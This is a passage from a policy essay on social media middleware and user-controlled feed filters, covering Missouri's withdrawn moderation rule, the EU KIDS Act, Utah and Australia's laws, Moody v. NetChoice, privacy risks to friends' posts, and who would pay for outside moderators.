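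The rule also left unclear which companies it covered. It exempted platforms with fewer than 50 million monthly users in the United States "and" fewer than a billion worldwide. Read literally, it covered a network with 60 million American users and 500 million worldwide, which fell below only the worldwide limit. But the Missouri Attorney General's *Fiscal Note*, the official cost estimate, counted only platforms that reached both figures. It found four, and named Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and TikTok in its calculations, so it is uncertain whether the rule covered X.

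The public could comment on the rule from June 16 to July 16, 2025, according to *Former Missouri AG shelves rule on social media moderation*. Bailey's office withdrew it in September, just before Bailey left to help run the FBI. Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025) report in *Former Missouri Attorney General Quietly Withdraws First of Its Kind Content Moderation* that the office cited doubts about whether platforms could carry out the rule, but rejected the argument that it lacked the authority to make it. A later attorney general could therefore try again.

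The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), one of the critics who had raised the practical problem, argued that users cannot swap moderation "like changing a phone case", because platforms build it into how they take in, analyse and rank posts. How serious this is depends on which part an outsider replaces. In *Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware*, the Yale legal scholar Madhavi Singh (2025) divides the process into four stages: the platform gathers its inventory, checks it for rule violations, narrows millions of posts to a few hundred candidates, and ranks those. An outsider replacing the second or third stage would need access to nearly everything, while one ranking or filtering the final few hundred posts would need only those.

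### Parents, data and an off switch

Most of the EU KIDS Act concerns age limits and safer design. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reports that the act would ban children under 13 from opening social media accounts. Platforms would also have to prove that their services are safe, according to EU Child Participation's *EU Kids Act*.

Section 6 of the draft would give guardians tools to limit screen time, manage a child's account settings and receive warnings about risks. *How the EU Kids Act Can Promote Interoperability for Online Safety* (Sheikh, 2026) explains that guardians could also use interoperable tools from other companies on very large platforms, which EU law defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The section would not help adults filter their own feeds. Guardians would set the rules for children, as parents do with Apple's Communication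 Safety, and a teenager might have little say in what the filter hid.

Sheikh favours the idea mainly because regulators are slow. Meta agreed to new parental controls in a $17.1 billion settlement in August 2026, but so far only in the United States, and the deal depends on rivals accepting similar terms. A parent with an outside tool could change a child's feed without waiting for the platform. The Commission intends these tools to supplement the platforms' own duties, which are already extensive. Since 2024 the Digital Services Act has required platforms open to minors to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security, and the Commission has published more than 60 pages of guidance on this duty alone (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

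Giving parents this benefit would reduce everyone else's privacy. Schmon (2026) objects in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the age limits would put online services behind age checks that adults would also have to pass. Guardian tools could add another check, because a platform would need some evidence that the person connecting a filter to a child's account is the child's guardian.

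Utah's law addresses a different problem. People stay on a network they dislike because their friends and old posts are there. The law requires social media companies to let users take their data, including their connections, to another service, and to keep sharing that data between services through open protocols. This is closer to Masnick's protocols than to Fukuyama's middleware. People could in principle move to a network with better filters without losing touch with their friends, but Facebook would not have to let an outside filter rearrange a Facebook feed.

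Under Australia's bill, platforms would still control the ranking, but users could turn it off. *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that users could then see posts in chronological order, and only from accounts they follow. The government released a draft on September 8, 2026, and by November 24 it had accepted amendments in return for the Australian Greens' support. American officials oppose the plan, citing censorship and control over American companies.

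The draft also covers harmful content shown to minors. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), the public health researcher Brooke Nickel welcomes the off switch as a way to avoid repeated exposure to misleading health claims. Users could avoid such claims from accounts they don't follow, but someone who follows a dishonest wellness influencer would still see every post.

The Australian bill would not let outside software in, but it could make local filters considerably more useful. If a user turned the platform's ranking off, a filter could load every post from followed accounts, perhaps 2,000 a day on Facebook, and choose the best 200 by the user's own rules. Bouncer's phone model takes three-quarters of a second per post, so it would need about 25 minutes to check 2,000 posts, and a smaller classifier would have to check most of them instead. An off switch would also not stop the platform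 from objecting to the automated scrolling and threatening the developer with legal action.

### What *Moody v. NetChoice* protects

Whether an American state can force platforms to accept outside filters depends largely on the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Florida and Texas had restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote posts, and supporters of the laws accused the platforms of suppressing conservative views. The Court sent both cases back for a fuller analysis without deciding whether either law was constitutional, but the majority explained how the First Amendment applies to social media feeds. A platform that uses its own standards to decide which posts to display, and in what order, is making "expressive choices", much as a newspaper editor does. A state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of opinion.

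The same opinion mentions that governments can protect people's access to many sources of information by enforcing competition laws. Missouri built its rule on this passage. When announcing the rule, the Missouri Attorney General called the decision a "roadmap".

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, had recommended a similar route to states, though he had New York and California in mind. In his view, Florida and Texas made the mistake of regulating what platforms do with posts and ignored the source of their power, which is that people can't leave a network without losing everyone on it. His argument for requiring middleware or interoperability runs as follows:

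1. The law would aim to increase competition, not to promote or suppress any opinion.
2. It would apply in the same way whatever the posts said, so courts would treat it as content-neutral and judge it less strictly.
3. The Supreme Court has upheld a comparable law. In 1997, in the second of the two *Turner* cases, it allowed Congress to make cable companies carry local broadcast stations, partly to preserve competition.
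4. Platforms could continue to moderate and recommend posts for everyone who wanted them to.

ICLE thinks Missouri's rule would have failed anyway. It cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, in which the Court held in 1974 that Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from politicians it had criticised. ICLE argues that if a user of a platform meant to be suitable for families picked a permissive moderator by mistake, the platform would have to display graphic material it would never have chosen to publish.

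Balkin and ICLE are partly arguing about different laws. When an outside filter hides or reorders posts, the platform has already chosen what to send, and the reader changes the result for private use. A subscriber who throws away the sports section doesn't infringe the newspaper's rights. A duty to show a post that the platform wants to delete is much closer to what Florida and Texas tried to do. Missouri's rule combined a duty to allow outside filters with a duty to show such posts, and the second duty made the whole rule easier to attack.

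A law limited to filtering would still face a challenge. Platforms could argue that the law forces them to build an interface for companies that would undo their editorial work. They could add that cable companies only passed on other people's channels, while *Moody* treats a feed as a platform's own expression. But the *Moody* majority left open whether the same protection covers a feed that only responds to users' behaviour and applies no standards of its own. A state could therefore argue that some ranking deserves less protection than moderation.

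Missouri's exceptions for threats and sexual material made the rule less dangerous, but a court could have held that they meant the rule was not content-neutral. Under the rule, if a court found that an exception made it unconstitutional, that exception would be dropped and the rest would remain. Without the exception for sexual material, platforms might have had to show sexually explicit posts to any user whose moderator allowed them.

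Federal law could also override a state mandate. Section 230 protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith, and this protection overrides inconsistent state laws. ICLE argues that Missouri would have punished platforms for this kind of removal. Balkin's reply to the general objection is that access laws would not make platforms liable for what their users say. That is true, but ICLE's objection is about removing posts, not hosting them. A state could avoid the conflict by requiring platforms to give filters access while leaving them free to delete what they like.

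### Other people's posts

Keller's worry about friends' data became one of the main objections to the Missouri rule. ICLE compares the rule with the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which Facebook's interface let an app collect data about its users and their friends. The app's operators obtained data from more than 50 million profiles.

Even a small number of users could expose almost everyone. Suppose that each person shares posts with 200 friends, and that 1% of people choose an outside moderator, independently of one another. The chance that none of a person's 200 friends has done so is

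0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13,

so about 87% of people would have their posts sent to at least one outside company. Missouri Attorney General staff expected up to 20% of users to choose an outside moderator, and at that rate practically nobody would escape.

The rule let platforms demand protection for passwords, resistance to hacking and a ban on scraping, but it did little to limit what moderators could do with the posts. It had no licensing system for moderators and did not forbid them to keep the posts or use them for advertising. Singh, who supports middleware, wants licences, audits and a privacy law to accompany it.

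ICLE also lists leaks from social networks, including a flaw in Twitter's interface that exposed contact details for 5.4 million accounts. These leaks show that any new interface for collecting posts in bulk is a risk, even if every company allowed to use it is honest. They provide little evidence about whether outside moderators would be careless, because the platforms built the faulty interfaces.

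Running the filter on the user's device removes most of this problem. ICLE doubted that there was any technical way to moderate a feed without giving the moderator access to friends' posts, but a moderator could supply a model and rules for the user's phone to apply. The platform would not need to open a bulk interface. Missouri's rule was written for hosted services, since it required platforms to give data to the moderator, but a future law could require access only for software on the user's device.

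A dishonest update would remain a risk, and a filter might also leak posts by accident. If the developer improves the model by collecting examples that users have corrected, those examples will include friends' posts. Some features may also still depend on a server, as Bouncer's detection of AI-generated images does.

A local filter also has less information than the platform. ICLE warns that outside moderators would often lack the full conversation, the author's history and the pattern of connections between accounts. If 300 new accounts each send one insult to a different person, each local filter processes only one rude message, but the platform can detect the campaign. Only the platform can stop it, and the platform is also better placed to report child abuse or a credible threat to the authorities.

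ICLE fears that platforms and outside moderators would leave such cases to each other. That concern is fair, and it is another reason to let platforms keep removing harmful material even for people who use their own filters. But ICLE is wrong to claim that Missouri failed to decide who would prevail if a platform considered a post an incitement to violence and the user's moderator did not. The Missouri Attorney General's text allowed the platform to remove such posts "to the exclusion of other content moderators".

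### Why governments regulate platforms, not filters

Governments mostly respond to harmful content by giving platforms more duties. The Australian government wants to "put the onus on digital service providers", as quoted by Scimex. One practical reason is that there are few large platforms, and each has offices, records and money. A regulator can demand internal documents, test a platform's moderation with sample posts, and impose a fine large enough to matter. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta in 2023 would have been about $8 billion. A similar threat against Tom Frazier, the only developer of Slop Mop, would end the tool.

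Regulators would also struggle to define a good filter. They can measure a platform's moderation against the law or the company's published rules, but there is no common standard when users each write their own list of topics, because one person's filter may need to hide a post that another's should keep. If the filters run on private devices, officials can't inspect the results without searching the devices, which would defeat much of the purpose of filtering locally.

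Missouri's record shows that a duty on a website is much easier to enforce. In October 2025 the same attorney general's office adopted age-check rules for websites with a substantial amount of pornography, according to the Missouri Secretary of State's *Missouri Register* (2025). An official can test compliance by opening the site. Every visit without a check counts as a violation, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day. The office withdrew a related requirement for phone operating systems because of the technical burden and concerns about children's data.

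A government can still help filters, because an access mandate is a duty on platforms. A regulator could enforce it without judging anyone's personal filter, by requesting the same feed through the platform's own app and through the route outside filters use, then checking whether both delivered the same posts at the same speed. If 500 posts arrived in the app and only 300 reached the filter, the platform would have to explain the difference.

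### Sylvain and Zuckerman

Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, doubts that user tools can do much about platforms' power. He discussed the question with Ethan Zuckerman at the Knight Institute's *Can Middleware Save Social Media?* event in Washington on March 27, 2026. According to Tyler, Zuckerman called middleware "a partial, incomplete, imperfect solution" but valued it as "a way of showing that another world is possible". Middleware could help win support for larger reforms. Zuckerman pointed to weekly screen-time reports on phones as a sign that people might use social media more deliberately if they had the means.

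Sylvain replied that there was "a structural problem that middleware does not answer". Platforms know far more about their users than users know about them, and they exploit this difference when they decide what to show. Sylvain argued that treating the user as the solution "doubles down on the problem we have now".

The evidence on how many people use filters favours Sylvain. Only 2.5% of Bluesky's users subscribed to a blocklist, even though the network makes subscribing easy. A filter also leaves most of the platform's data collection untouched. If Bouncer hides a post on someone's laptop, X still records whom that person follows, what they click and how long they stay.

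But user tools can reduce the difference in knowledge that worries Sylvain. For example, the 2022 experiment on hiding toxic posts gave outsiders an estimate of what such posts are worth to Facebook and Twitter. A regulator could use such findings to decide what to require of platforms. This supports Zuckerman's view that imperfect tools can prepare the way for reform, even if most people never install one.

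### Who would pay?

Missouri estimated that its rule would cost the four platforms up to $41.96 million in the first year and $11.96 million in each later year. Of the first year's cost, $34.6 million was for building and running the connection to outside moderators, and $7.36 million was for the moderation itself.

The Missouri Attorney General based the second figure on rough assumptions. About 4.6 million people in Missouri use Facebook, and the office assumed that 20% of them, or 920,000, would choose an outside moderator. At $2.50 per person per year, their moderation would cost $2.3 million a year. The office described this as a cost to Facebook, but the proposed rule did not require platforms to pay moderators, so a new company could have had a legal right to the data and still had no income.

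A price of $2.50 per user per year is plausible for a simple AI filter, since Slop Mop's model fees work out to about $1.80. That price is far too low for a filter like Puffin, the YouTube comment filter, which cost $20 to $30 per user per week, or for a service with human moderators. A service that attracted a tenth of the 920,000 would receive $230,000 a year, which might pay for one or two engineers.

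Singh sets two conditions for a market that could support more than this. The first is that platforms must be required to give everyone access to their interfaces on the same terms. Otherwise, a platform can cut off any outside company that becomes a threat, and investors are unlikely to fund a filter that a platform can disable. For example, Facebook changed its interface after Twitter bought the video app Vine, and Vine's users could no longer upload their videos to Facebook.

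Singh's second, much more drastic condition would forbid platforms to offer their own recommendation algorithms. Platforms would store and supply the posts, and other companies would compete to rank them. Otherwise, Singh argues, a platform would find technical ways to make its own feed work better than its competitors' feeds, and tired or cautious users would stay with the brand they knew.

Missouri's rule met the first condition, at least on paper, but not the second. It relied on a choice screen to overcome people's habits, and both Singh and ICLE think choice screens have failed. ICLE notes that after the EU made Microsoft offer Windows users a choice of browsers, a software bug removed the screen for months without regulators or competitors noticing. ICLE concludes that people like familiar products and that regulators should not interfere, while Singh concludes that the familiar product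 must be removed. Missouri's officials also seem to have doubted that a choice screen would change many people's habits, since they expected more than 80% of users to stay with a platform's own moderation even with no option selected in advance.

A ban on platforms' own ranking would do more than any other condition to create customers for outside moderators. In Missouri, all 4.6 million Facebook users would need one, five times the number in the official estimate. But the ban would also take away a feed that many people are happy with, and Singh accepts that the replacements might be clumsy at first. It is also the condition a state is least able to impose, because *Moody* treats a platform's own selection of posts as protected expression. A US court would probably strike down a law that forbids that expression outright.

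A few companies might also come to dominate the new market. Singh acknowledges that the American telephone industry consolidated again after the government broke up AT&T in the 1980s, but argues that the years of competition in between led to modems, online services and a burst of patents. The comparison supports trying middleware for social media, but gives little reason to expect a lasting variety of moderators.

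If people won't pay for filters, a law could make platforms share some of their revenue, as Fukuyama suggested. A payment of $2.50 per user would take between 5% and 6% of the $45 or so that Meta earned per Facebook user in 2023. The payment should be a fixed amount per user, because moderators who earned a share of the advertising their users saw would have the same reason as Meta to keep people scrolling. Adblock Plus shows a related danger, since it takes money from some advertisers to let their ads through its filter.

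Filters that run on the user's device need much less money than a hosted moderator, and most of it pays someone to repair them whenever the platform changes its page. A law could reduce that cost by requiring platforms to deliver posts to the device in a stable, documented format. A volunteer could then maintain a filter for years without the permanent income a hosted moderator would need.
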